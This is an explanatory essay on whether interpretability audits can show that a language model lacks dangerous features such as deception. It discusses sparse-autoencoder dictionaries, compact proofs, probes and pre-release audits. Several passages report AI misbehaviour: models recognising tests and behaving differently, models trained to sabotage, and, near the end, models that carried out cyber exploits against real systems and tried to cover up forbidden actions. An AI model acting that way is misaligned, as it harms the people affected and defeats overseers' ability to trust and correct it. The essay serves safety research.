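An auditor who sees no sign of the behaviour in 10 million independent tokens can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3 in 10 million. A rate below that limit could still produce up to 300,000 occurrences, on average, in a trillion tokens from the same distribution. To lower that number to one, the auditor would need 3 trillion tokens without a sign of the behaviour.

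In practice the limit is weaker, because tokens from the same conversation aren't independent. Ten million tokens might come from 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. If the behaviour depends on what the conversation is about, the auditor has in effect run 10,000 tests, and can only say that it occurs in fewer than 3 conversations in 10,000. The limit also doesn't apply to people who choose their inputs, because someone who discovers a prompt that sets off the behaviour can use it as often as they like.

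### Behaviour that has no feature

These calculations assume that a dangerous behaviour corresponds to something an auditor could put on a list. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, questioned that assumption in 2024. He thought the evidence supported the weak claim that models represent many things as directions. A stronger claim is that they represent everything this way, so that one could describe the whole computation in terms of directions. Checking a model feature by feature requires the stronger claim to be true, and people must also be able to understand each direction on its own. Smith called the combination of these two claims the strong feature hypothesis and thought it was probably false.

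One of Smith's examples is a chess program that prefers move A to move B because it searched 200 moves ahead and A led to better positions on average. In a sense the program knows that A is better, but the reasons lie in the search as a whole, and no variable contains them. A researcher could find the variable that records the choice, but they could also learn the choice by watching the program play. Smith took the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something tacitly, through how it behaves, without representing it anywhere. Another example is that many animals act as though they were trying to maximise their reproductive success, but they do it through many separate behaviours, and nothing inside them needs to represent that goal.

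A language model could mislead people in the same way. Suppose 1,000 neurons each respond to a different kind of customer question, and each makes the model a little more likely to leave out one particular drawback of a company's products. Every neuron could have an accurate and innocent label, such as "questions about battery life", and the complete list of labels would still have no entry for misleading customers.

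Smith also worried that some variables may do a clear job inside the model but have no meaning in terms of the text, like a counter that tracks how often a step in a program has run. Reading the passages on which such a variable is active wouldn't explain it. He also thought that larger dictionaries could make the description worse. If a model represents coloured shapes using three colours and three shapes, it has six features. A dictionary with room for more might instead learn nine latents, one for each combination, and hide the simpler structure that the model uses.

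One reader argued in the comments that if a model has to make a decision at some layer, a boundary should separate the activations that lead to each choice, and so there should be a direction that crosses it. Smith replied that the question was ultimately empirical, and that the best evidence for directions was the number of robust examples people had found, including the Golden Gate Bridge latent. The reader's argument works best for behaviour that depends on a single decision, such as whether to refuse a request, and less well for a bias spread over many small choices.

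Another reader pointed out that when researchers fail to understand part of a model, the model may not be using directions there, or it may be using directions that mean nothing to people. In either case, an auditor couldn't show that a dangerous feature is absent. Smith thought researchers could in principle tell the two cases apart by finding a structure that clearly does something useful but doesn't fit the description in terms of directions. The same reader had tested steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and found that many concepts didn't steer well. The reader took this as weak evidence against the strong version.

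Smith later wrote that he should have been more confident. He had come to see one problem as fatal to the idea that every feature has a clear meaning by itself. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, one still has to explain how the feature understands the concept.

*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* applies the objection to deception. Calling a system deceptive describes it in terms of beliefs and aims, whereas interpretability describes it in terms of algorithms, and nobody knows how the two descriptions correspond. In the convenient case, one internal variable corresponds to one intention, as the "refusal direction" seems to for refusing. But an intention might also be built from several simpler ones, be implemented in several overlapping ways, or emerge from a process too complex to summarise. Borrowing an example from the philosopher Gilbert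 Ryle, the essay compares someone looking for a single deception variable to a visitor who has seen all the colleges and libraries in Oxford and asks where the university is.

The essay suggests studying the abilities that deception requires, such as modelling the world, oneself and the user, pursuing a goal over time, and reasoning without showing it. This could be useful research, but it doesn't give an auditor an easy way to show that a dangerous feature is absent. An ordinary helpful assistant needs most of these abilities too, so the auditor will probably find them in any capable model.

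None of this is evidence that a particular model tacitly deceives anyone. But the case for listing features depends on deception having a feature, and so far there is much less support for that than for the existence of features in general.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

An auditor with a proof would no longer depend on samples of text. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has been trying to combine interpretability with formal verification. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the hope that researchers who understand a network deeply enough could verify that it won't behave dangerously in situations nobody foresaw. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which ARC supported, shows how this can work on a very small scale.

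They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one attention head and no MLP block, and so no neurons. They worked out that the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies whatever it attends to. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

With only 16.8 million possible inputs, one can prove this by trying them all, which takes a minute or two. But the computation needed grows very quickly as inputs get longer. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), a podcast interview, Gross estimated that checking every list of 20 numbers would take about as much computation as training GPT-4.

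A compact proof gets around this by using the explanation to handle many inputs together. It has two parts. One is a program $C$ that takes a model's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any weights at all,

$$C(\text{model}) \le \text{accuracy of the model}$$

Running the program on a particular model then gives an accuracy that the model is guaranteed to reach. The researchers measured a proof's length by how much computation the program uses, and didn't count the time they spent finding the proof.

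For the guarantee to hold, the proof has to set every unexplained part of the model to the values that would do the most harm, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. This is much harsher than mean ablation. Suppose the explained parts of a model give the right answer a lead of 5 over its nearest rival, and six unexplained parts each raise or lower that lead by 1. If these act like independent coin tosses, the right answer wins 63 times out of 64. But without information about how the six parts interact, a proof must allow for all of them lowering the lead at once, to −1, so it can't count the model as correct.

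The proofs that used more of the explanation were far shorter, but they guaranteed less:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, average | Operations needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Try every input | 99.9% | 141 trillion |
| Treat attention, copying and the direct path separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the fact that attention depends on a number's size | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also use a cheaper limit on the noise in attention | 31.6% | 2 million |

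The second proof needs about four million times less computing than trying every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It works because if one of these models is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers in each, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. The program therefore only has to check the simple sequences, and there are far fewer of those.

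The later proofs guarantee so much less because of what the researchers call structureless noise. In the calculation that sets the attention pattern, one direction, which corresponds to the size of the number, is about 620 times as strong as the next. The rest looks almost random and has little effect on the answers. But the calculation multiplies several matrices together, and each has a small unexplained remainder. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and allowed for the worst way the remainders could combine, the limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

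Suppose each step of a computation has an unexplained part one tenth the size of the explained part. After four steps, the worst-case error is $1.1^4 - 1$, or 46% of the signal. After 32 steps, the number of layers in Llama 3.1 8B, it is about 20 times the signal. In these small models, the researchers could limit the error by multiplying the matrices out first. That takes more computation, and it doesn't work when there are nonlinear functions between the matrices, as in an MLP block.

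Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why noise fails to build up in a network. One could stop bounding the worst case and treat the noise as random, which is how Gross sees ARC's related work on heuristic arguments. The bounds would be much better but no longer guaranteed. Treating the noise as random also carries some risk, because in one of the small models the real remainder gave a bound about four standard deviations worse than random numbers with similar statistics did.

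Proofs can also use dictionaries. In the interview, Gross described a project that used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of all layers joined together. The first step in the proof is to calculate what the model's accuracy would be if the crosscoder described it perfectly. The next is to measure how far the crosscoder's version of each input is from the real one, and to calculate how much a difference of that size could change the output. Doing this for every input would save no computation, so the proof runs each latent through the network separately and adds an upper bound on how much pairs of latents interact. The computation therefore grows with the square of the number of latents. A dictionary with 262,000 latents has 34 billion pairs, and the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 580 trillion.

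The crosscoder proof accounts for the worst the reconstruction error could do, as an absence claim requires. It also shows how demanding this is. Gross said in 2025 that he hadn't met any obstacle that looked fundamental, but that some networks might need further training to suppress the noise before anyone could prove much about them.

In principle the method could prove absence by showing that no input leads to a certain failure, since the proofs already find the worst case within each group of inputs. Gross warned, though, that the bounds might be much worse. The failure would also need a formal definition, which exists for "outputs a number that isn't the largest" but not for "deceives the user". For now, the method may be more practical for grading explanations, the use that *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) emphasises. A more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound, which is a more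 reliable test than whether a person finds a label plausible.

### What dictionary users can do about the error

Someone who can't prove that the error is harmless might instead monitor it and raise an alarm when it looks unusual. The error's length is a poor signal. In the earlier example, the error had length 3.16. If a feature missing from the dictionary adds a component of length 1 at right angles to the rest, the error grows to $\sqrt{10 + 1} \approx 3.32$, an increase of 5%. With a readout of length 2 along the new component, the same change raises a logit by 2 and multiplies the odds by about 7. The alarm would have to detect a 5% change in a length that already varies from token to token.

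The auditor could do better by predicting the error's length from the activation, which works well in the middle layers, and monitoring the part of the length that the prediction doesn't explain. Alternatively, the auditor could monitor the error's direction. Simple detectors have found traces of memorised documents in the error, but researchers could train them on documents they already knew to be memorised or not memorised, and nobody has such examples for an unknown behaviour. If the dangerous computation also runs on ordinary text, an alarm for unusual errors will not flag it.

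A more direct test is to delete the error and see whether a behaviour survives. If it does, the latents are enough to produce it, and an explanation in terms of latents could be right. But the error may contain a backup mechanism, so the auditor should also restore the error while suppressing the latents. If the behaviour disappears when the error is deleted, the error may have contained part of the mechanism, or deleting it may have damaged the model in general. These tests are useful for a behaviour that someone has already seen, but they can't be used to search for unknown behaviours.

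The most radical option is for the company to deploy the rebuilt model, in which the dictionary's version replaces the original activations. This removes whatever was in the error, so the company doesn't need to know what it contained. A reader of Nanda's essay suggested a form of this, in which someone who understands 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out any deception circuit in the remaining 0.1%.

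The rebuilt model has to be the one people use. Otherwise it is only a stand-in, like the bridged sparse models. Barez and colleagues warn against inferring that the original is clean from a clean stand-in.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal replaced the residual stream of Llama-3-8B at just one layer and measured the model's loss in bits per token. They first mixed its predictions half and half with uniform guessing so that no single mistake could count too heavily. A model that guesses uniformly scores 16.97 bits per token.

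| Layer replaced | Loss in bits (5.29 without the dictionary) | Same top prediction as the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 15.72 | 0.8% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 18% |
| 24 | 7.90 | 47% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 67% |

Even in the best case, the rebuilt model chose a different token a third of the time, and at layer 4 it was barely better than guessing. Dictionaries run with more active latents would probably do less damage. Replacing one layer also isn't enough to show that a dangerous feature is absent. Everything from earlier layers has to pass through the latents, but the later layers still compute with ordinary neurons and attention heads, and could contain a mechanism of their own. Removing the error everywhere means replacing every layer, which lets the damage accumulate.

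Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal were after something else, a guarantee about the original model obtained through the rebuilt one. Apart from allowances for limited data, their bound is

$$R(M) \le R(h) + \varepsilon + \Delta\,\eta$$

$R(M)$ is the original model's average loss on new text, and $R(h)$ is the loss of the rebuilt model when it may use only latents seen in an earlier sample. $\varepsilon$ is the average change in loss from rebuilding, $\eta$ is how often new text needs a latent outside that sample, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss, about 17 bits. At layer 30 the bound is 6.2 + 0.9 + 0.05, or about 7.2 bits. At layer 4 it is 15.7 + 10.4 + 0.2, or 26.3 bits, which is worse than guessing. The bound was no better than guessing at any tested layer from 4 to 16, and no amount of extra data would have changed that. The difference between layers was much smaller in GPT-2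 small.

Even a tight bound of this kind would not help with rare behaviour, because it applies to the average loss. A behaviour that occurs on one token in a million can change the average by at most 17 millionths of a bit. The researchers present the method only as a check on whether the dictionary preserves the model's predictions, and make no claim about individual latents.

Running the rebuilt model also doesn't meet the other requirements for claiming that a feature is absent. One reply to the suggestion under Nanda's essay said that no existing explanation accounts for more than roughly 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model that it covers. Another said that a rebuilt activation could still carry hidden information, either through latents that don't mean quite what people think or through their exact values. A latent that ranges from 0 to 10 can take 10,000 values at three decimal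 places, and a label like "medical advice" doesn't distinguish between them. Rounding the values would remove these small differences but further reduce accuracy.

The remaining option is to narrow the claim. Barez and colleagues recommend that every report state how much of the model the researchers examined and with what tools. An auditor would then write that no deception circuit turned up among the units and connections with the top 10% of importance scores, rather than that none exists. A claim about specific inputs and a specific mechanism can be stronger. For instance, an auditor could report that turning off a certain group of latents never changed the recommended dose in 50,000 recorded conversations about medicines. Anyone with the model can check this, and the reconstruction error doesn't undermine it, because the test runs on the original model with the error left in place.

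The narrower claim does not cover mechanisms that nobody named or inputs outside the recorded set. How much this matters depends on how the model is used. Users can type anything into a general chatbot, so most of its inputs will fall outside any set an auditor could record. But a company that uses a model to sort forms with a few fixed fields can refuse all other inputs. If there are only a few million possible forms, the company can run the model on every one, and then it doesn't need a list of features.

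## What have safety audits been able to conclude from these tools?

Auditors have used interpretability tools mostly to find problems and to explain behaviour that someone had already noticed. Both tasks require evidence that something is present in the model. An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the meaning of that result depends on how often the audit would miss a real problem.

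### Looking for a planted problem

One way to test these tools is to plant a problem in a model and see who finds it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes such an exercise at the company. A "red team" gave a model an alignment problem, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" tried to identify it. More than one blue team succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools, which suggests that the tools helped but weren't essential.

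The exercise is good evidence that auditors can find a hidden problem when they know there is one, but much weaker evidence about what a clean audit means. The blue teams knew something was wrong with the model, so none of them had to decide when to stop searching and pass it.

Repeated exercises could put a number on this. Suppose one model in ten has a certain kind of problem, and an audit finds 75% of such problems and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has the problem anyway is

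$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.25}{0.1 \times 0.25 + 0.9} \approx 2.7\%$$

The audit has cut the risk by almost three quarters, which is useful but doesn't come close to ruling the problem out. To lower the risk to 0.1%, the audit would have to find about 99.1% of problems. To show with 95% confidence that it does, auditors would have to catch the planted problem in every one of about 330 test models. Even then, planted problems might be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training.

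According to the title of a January 2026 post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, pre-deployment auditing can catch an "overt saboteur", meaning a model trained to sabotage Anthropic openly. Such sabotage also shows in the model's outputs, so catching it doesn't require much knowledge of the model's internals.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents equipped with the paper's new interpretability tool outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data. This ability matters for outside auditors, who may not have access to that data. An auditor with access might find the source of a planted problem by searching the data, without looking inside the model.

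### Audits of models before release

The new tool is a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a written description instead of a list of latents. One language model turns the activation $x$ into text, and a second turns the text back into an activation $\hat{x}$. Both start as copies of the model under study. Reinforcement learning then trains them together to bring $\hat{x}$ close to $x$, so a description scores well if the second model can rebuild the activation from it.

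Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. They helped diagnose safety-relevant behaviours and uncovered cases in which the model apparently identified a conversation as a test, though its output did not mention this. Such cases weaken the evidence from behavioural tests, because a model that detects a test may behave differently elsewhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the findings with independent methods. These checks matter because NLA training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful to the model.

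An NLA has no fixed dictionary, so a concept can appear in a description even if no latent corresponds to it. But this also means an auditor has no list of features to work through. If deception doesn't appear in a description, the activation may have nothing to do with deception, or the first model may have left it out because including it would hardly have improved the reconstruction. Training on average error gives faint or rare content little weight in an NLA, as it does in a dictionary.

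Evaluation awareness, the tendency to treat a situation as a test, had come up in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) named Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness as one of the case studies that had influenced him. In that work, simple steering, by adding or suppressing a direction, did better than more elaborate methods.

Steering can give stronger evidence than reading a label, because it changes the model and shows how its behaviour responds. If suppressing a "this is a test" direction makes a model behave worse, its good behaviour depended at least partly on something the intervention removed. If nothing changes, the model's behaviour may not depend on whether it is in a test, or the researchers may have found the wrong direction or only one of several.

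Work on neurons has supported similar claims. The medical-advice test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave strong evidence about what certain neurons do on one prompt and its variations, but none about the model's other ways of giving bad advice.

Tigges and colleagues have tried to make neuron descriptions more reliable by testing them in several ways, including whether a description is good enough to simulate the neuron's activations. One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare "Tornado" mode. A label that mentioned only Colorado would describe most of the neuron's activity correctly but omit the rare mode. This kind of mistake is more worrying for an audit because the description could still get a high average score.

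### A latent for harmful intent

A simpler way to look for a known concept is a linear probe. Researchers collect activations from examples with and without the concept, and train a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that the score

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

is high for the first group and low for the second. A probe doesn't need a dictionary, and it costs almost nothing to run. If a dictionary captures the concepts a model uses, though, a probe built from a few latents ought to have an advantage on unfamiliar text, because it has less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

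Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The task was to detect whether a user's prompt had harmful intent, whether or not the model refused it. They took harmful prompts from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions.

They then made both groups harder to recognise. They wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. They also turned some dangerous-looking text into harmless requests, for instance by asking the model only to count its words. A probe that only looked for alarming words would therefore make many mistakes.

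The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 examples and set aside 1,014 similar ones for validation. A further 3,850 test examples came from different datasets and included jailbreaks and harmless transformations that weren't in the training data. A prompt has many tokens, so they had to choose where to apply a probe. Taking the highest value across all tokens generally worked best.

Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. The probes built from latents did worse:

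| What the probe could use | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The full activation | Nearly perfect on familiar and unfamiliar prompts |
| One latent | Could not fit even the training examples |
| About 20 latents | Good on familiar prompts, distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones |
| The dictionary's rebuilt activation | Significantly worse than the full activation on unfamiliar prompts |

The last row points to the reconstruction error. Since $x = \hat{x} + e$, the score of a probe on the full activation splits into two parts:

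$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot e$$

The probe on the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ did worse than the probe on the original activation, even though it could use any direction in $\hat{x}$. Smith and colleagues took this as a sign that the dictionary discards information about harmful intent. The number of latents in the probe can't explain the loss, because this probe had access to the contribution of every active latent.

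The failure of the single latents may be the most important result for claims that a feature is absent. An auditor who found no latent that tracks harmful intent in this dictionary might have concluded that the model had no such information. That conclusion would have been false, because a direction in the same activations separates harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly.

An auditor needs to know whether the model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and the SAE's dictionary would have misled them about this even if the SAE was working as intended. Smith and colleagues accept that it could have been, because harmful intent may not be a basic concept for the model and the probe could be combining many simpler ones.

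A lack of chat data in training explained part of the gap. The original Gemma Scope dictionaries for the chat model were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, so the researchers trained some new dictionaries from scratch on real chat replies and adapted others with shorter further training. Both kinds improved by about the same amount, but further training closed only about half the gap to the ordinary probe. Resetting some latents first, to free them to learn chat concepts, made no clear difference, and neither did adding the refusal prompts used to train the probes.

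The dictionaries did help in one way, by exposing accidental differences between the two datasets, such as prompts that ended in brackets, which a probe could have used as a shortcut. The researchers removed these differences before the main comparison, which may have helped the ordinary probes. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without SAEs could spot accidental patterns and poor-quality data similarly well. They didn't rule out SAEs being useful for other tasks.

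Probes also have serious limits. They need labelled examples, so they can't search for unknown dangers. Their accuracy is an average over a test set. Even a probe that classified all 3,850 unfamiliar examples correctly could have an error rate of up to about 1 in 1,300, at 95% confidence, and that bound would apply only to prompts like those in the test.

### Why Google DeepMind changed its priorities

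Smith and colleagues found the probe results disheartening but not decisive on their own. Other groups had reported similar disappointments when they used SAEs to steer models or make them forget information. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a major advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find practical tasks on which they beat simpler methods. It therefore gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, but kept SAEs available for investigating strange behaviour and generating hypotheses.

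The team also found a flaw in how researchers usually report a dictionary's readability. They average the scores of randomly chosen latents, so a latent that fires constantly counts as much as one that almost never fires. Suppose 99 readable latents each fire on one token in 1,000, and one unreadable latent fires on half of all tokens. The dictionary is 99% readable by the usual count, but the readable latents account for only about 17% of the activations. Smith and colleagues explored weighting each latent's score by how often it fires.

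That score would give a better idea of how much ordinary activity an auditor understands. It would be worse for rare dangers, because a latent that fires once in ten million tokens would hardly affect it. An audit report could reasonably include both numbers.

By December 2025 the change had spread to the team's whole programme. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a focus on problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well. The team chooses problems it is well placed to work on and measures its progress through experiments. This makes it easier to tell whether a tool works, because a task such as detecting harmful prompts has right answers to check against, while nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with a dictionary.

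### How reliable could a scan become?

In 2025, Amodei hoped for something much more ambitious, a check like a brain scan that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems in a leading model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. A company would scan a model, train it to correct the problems found, and scan it again. He said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

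He argued, in part, that behaviour is poor evidence about deception. Asking a model whether it is honest, he wrote, is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but nobody would rely on it. Internal evidence could also settle disputes about whether models have dangerous tendencies, which in his view had rested largely on vague theoretical arguments.

His optimism didn't depend on having a complete list. Anthropic had counted more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the dictionary had found at most about 3% of the concepts, or about 1% if only the 12 million live latents count. A scan could still find most serious problems if they involved common concepts, but it would be weak evidence that a rare concept was absent.

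Nanda once shared the view that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* he argued that people who held it were applying a double standard. They rightly pointed out that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but assumed that interpretability didn't have equally deep ones. (He later added that Amodei's essay doesn't explicitly make the stronger claim that interpretability is the only reliable path.)

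Besides the difficulty of proving a negative, he doubted that researchers could measure their progress reliably. They can't check an explanation against the truth, so they use substitutes of varying quality and can't be sure how much progress they are making. Explained variance, one such substitute, was badly misleading in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test, where it was high even when most features were missing.

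Models also seem to contain some clean structure and a long tail of odd rules, special cases and half-learned behaviour. Nanda guessed that deception would be in the clean part but wasn't sure. If he is right, an auditor who understands the main mechanisms will probably find any deception, and the unexplained remainder matters less, even if it is large. Otherwise, the auditor may have to understand the whole tail.

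He tentatively suggested that "high reliability" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome. He doubted that any current method could achieve this for superintelligent systems, with an exception for research by large numbers of AI systems, which might find better methods or inspect every latent in detail. That would remove the shortage of labour, but even a perfect reading of every latent would leave the reconstruction error unexamined.

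One reader of the essay thought it underestimated the value of looking inside models. The reader argued that companies put much more effort into making commercial models sound friendly than researchers put into their experimental models, so questioning a model may work well in a study and badly on a real product, while its internals remain informative. Nanda agreed in principle. Another reader argued that an auditor who found a deceptive model might be unable to convince anyone else with internal evidence alone, which would be a problem even for claims that a dangerous feature is present.

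Nanda concluded that interpretability should be one layer among several. A flawed check can still be useful if it tends to miss different cases from the others. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of dangerous conversations, and either can raise an alarm. Together they miss 4% if their failures are independent, but 20% if they miss exactly the same conversations.

The miss rate also depends on how the checks are combined. Nanda suggests running a cheap probe on everything and a more expensive test, such as a language model that reads the conversation, only on what the probe flags. This saves money and reduces false alarms, but the expensive test never runs on anything the probe missed. With the same independent 20% failure rates, the pair catches 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and misses 36%. To reduce misses, a company would have to run the expensive test on at least some conversations that the probe had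 passed.

By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had also turned from decomposing models completely to more immediate problems. One reason Lindsey gives is that Claude and other AI systems had done things their developers did not want, including carrying out cyber exploits against real people and systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators needed to know what had driven those decisions and explain it to the public.

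Another reason was that the written reasoning of new models was becoming a less dependable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help predict how training will affect the alignment of future models.

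The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, alongside more basic research. Investigating a known incident is far more manageable than reading a whole model because it starts with an action and a record of what the model was doing. It can succeed even if most of the model remains unexplained. Lindsey's reasons make internal evidence more urgent, but a complete inventory is still just as hard to produce.

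### What companies and lawmakers can ask for

Any language model as large as those companies now release would fail the standard of enumerative safety, because nobody understands every feature in one.

Amodei opposed a legal requirement for scans in 2025, although he hoped they would become a key part of how companies test their most capable models. The method was so new that it wasn't clear what a law should require. He preferred a rule requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model. Under that rule, a company would have to describe its search but wouldn't have to complete it.

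In some fields the law already requires a narrower kind of explanation. Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessments, where decisions must be explainable. An explanation of one decision has to cover only what produced it, so an auditor could provide one without accounting for the rest of the model, provided that the circuit they identified really did produce the decision.

Anthropic states its overall judgement of a new model as a level of risk. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". Anthropic changed its estimate because disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations made it less certain.

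The card also makes a negative claim about the model's abilities. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not functionally replace the rare experts whose skills limit the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. Experts can test a claim like this by trying to get useful help from the model and grading the results. In an exercise with the model's successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, no team's report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

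In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the successor's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model fell short of the threshold. But he objected that Anthropic hadn't made clear what score would have crossed it, and he thought such decisions came down to impressions. A published cut-off would at least let outsiders check the reasoning. It wouldn't show what the model represents, since a model can have many features for pathogens and still be unable to produce a feasible plan.
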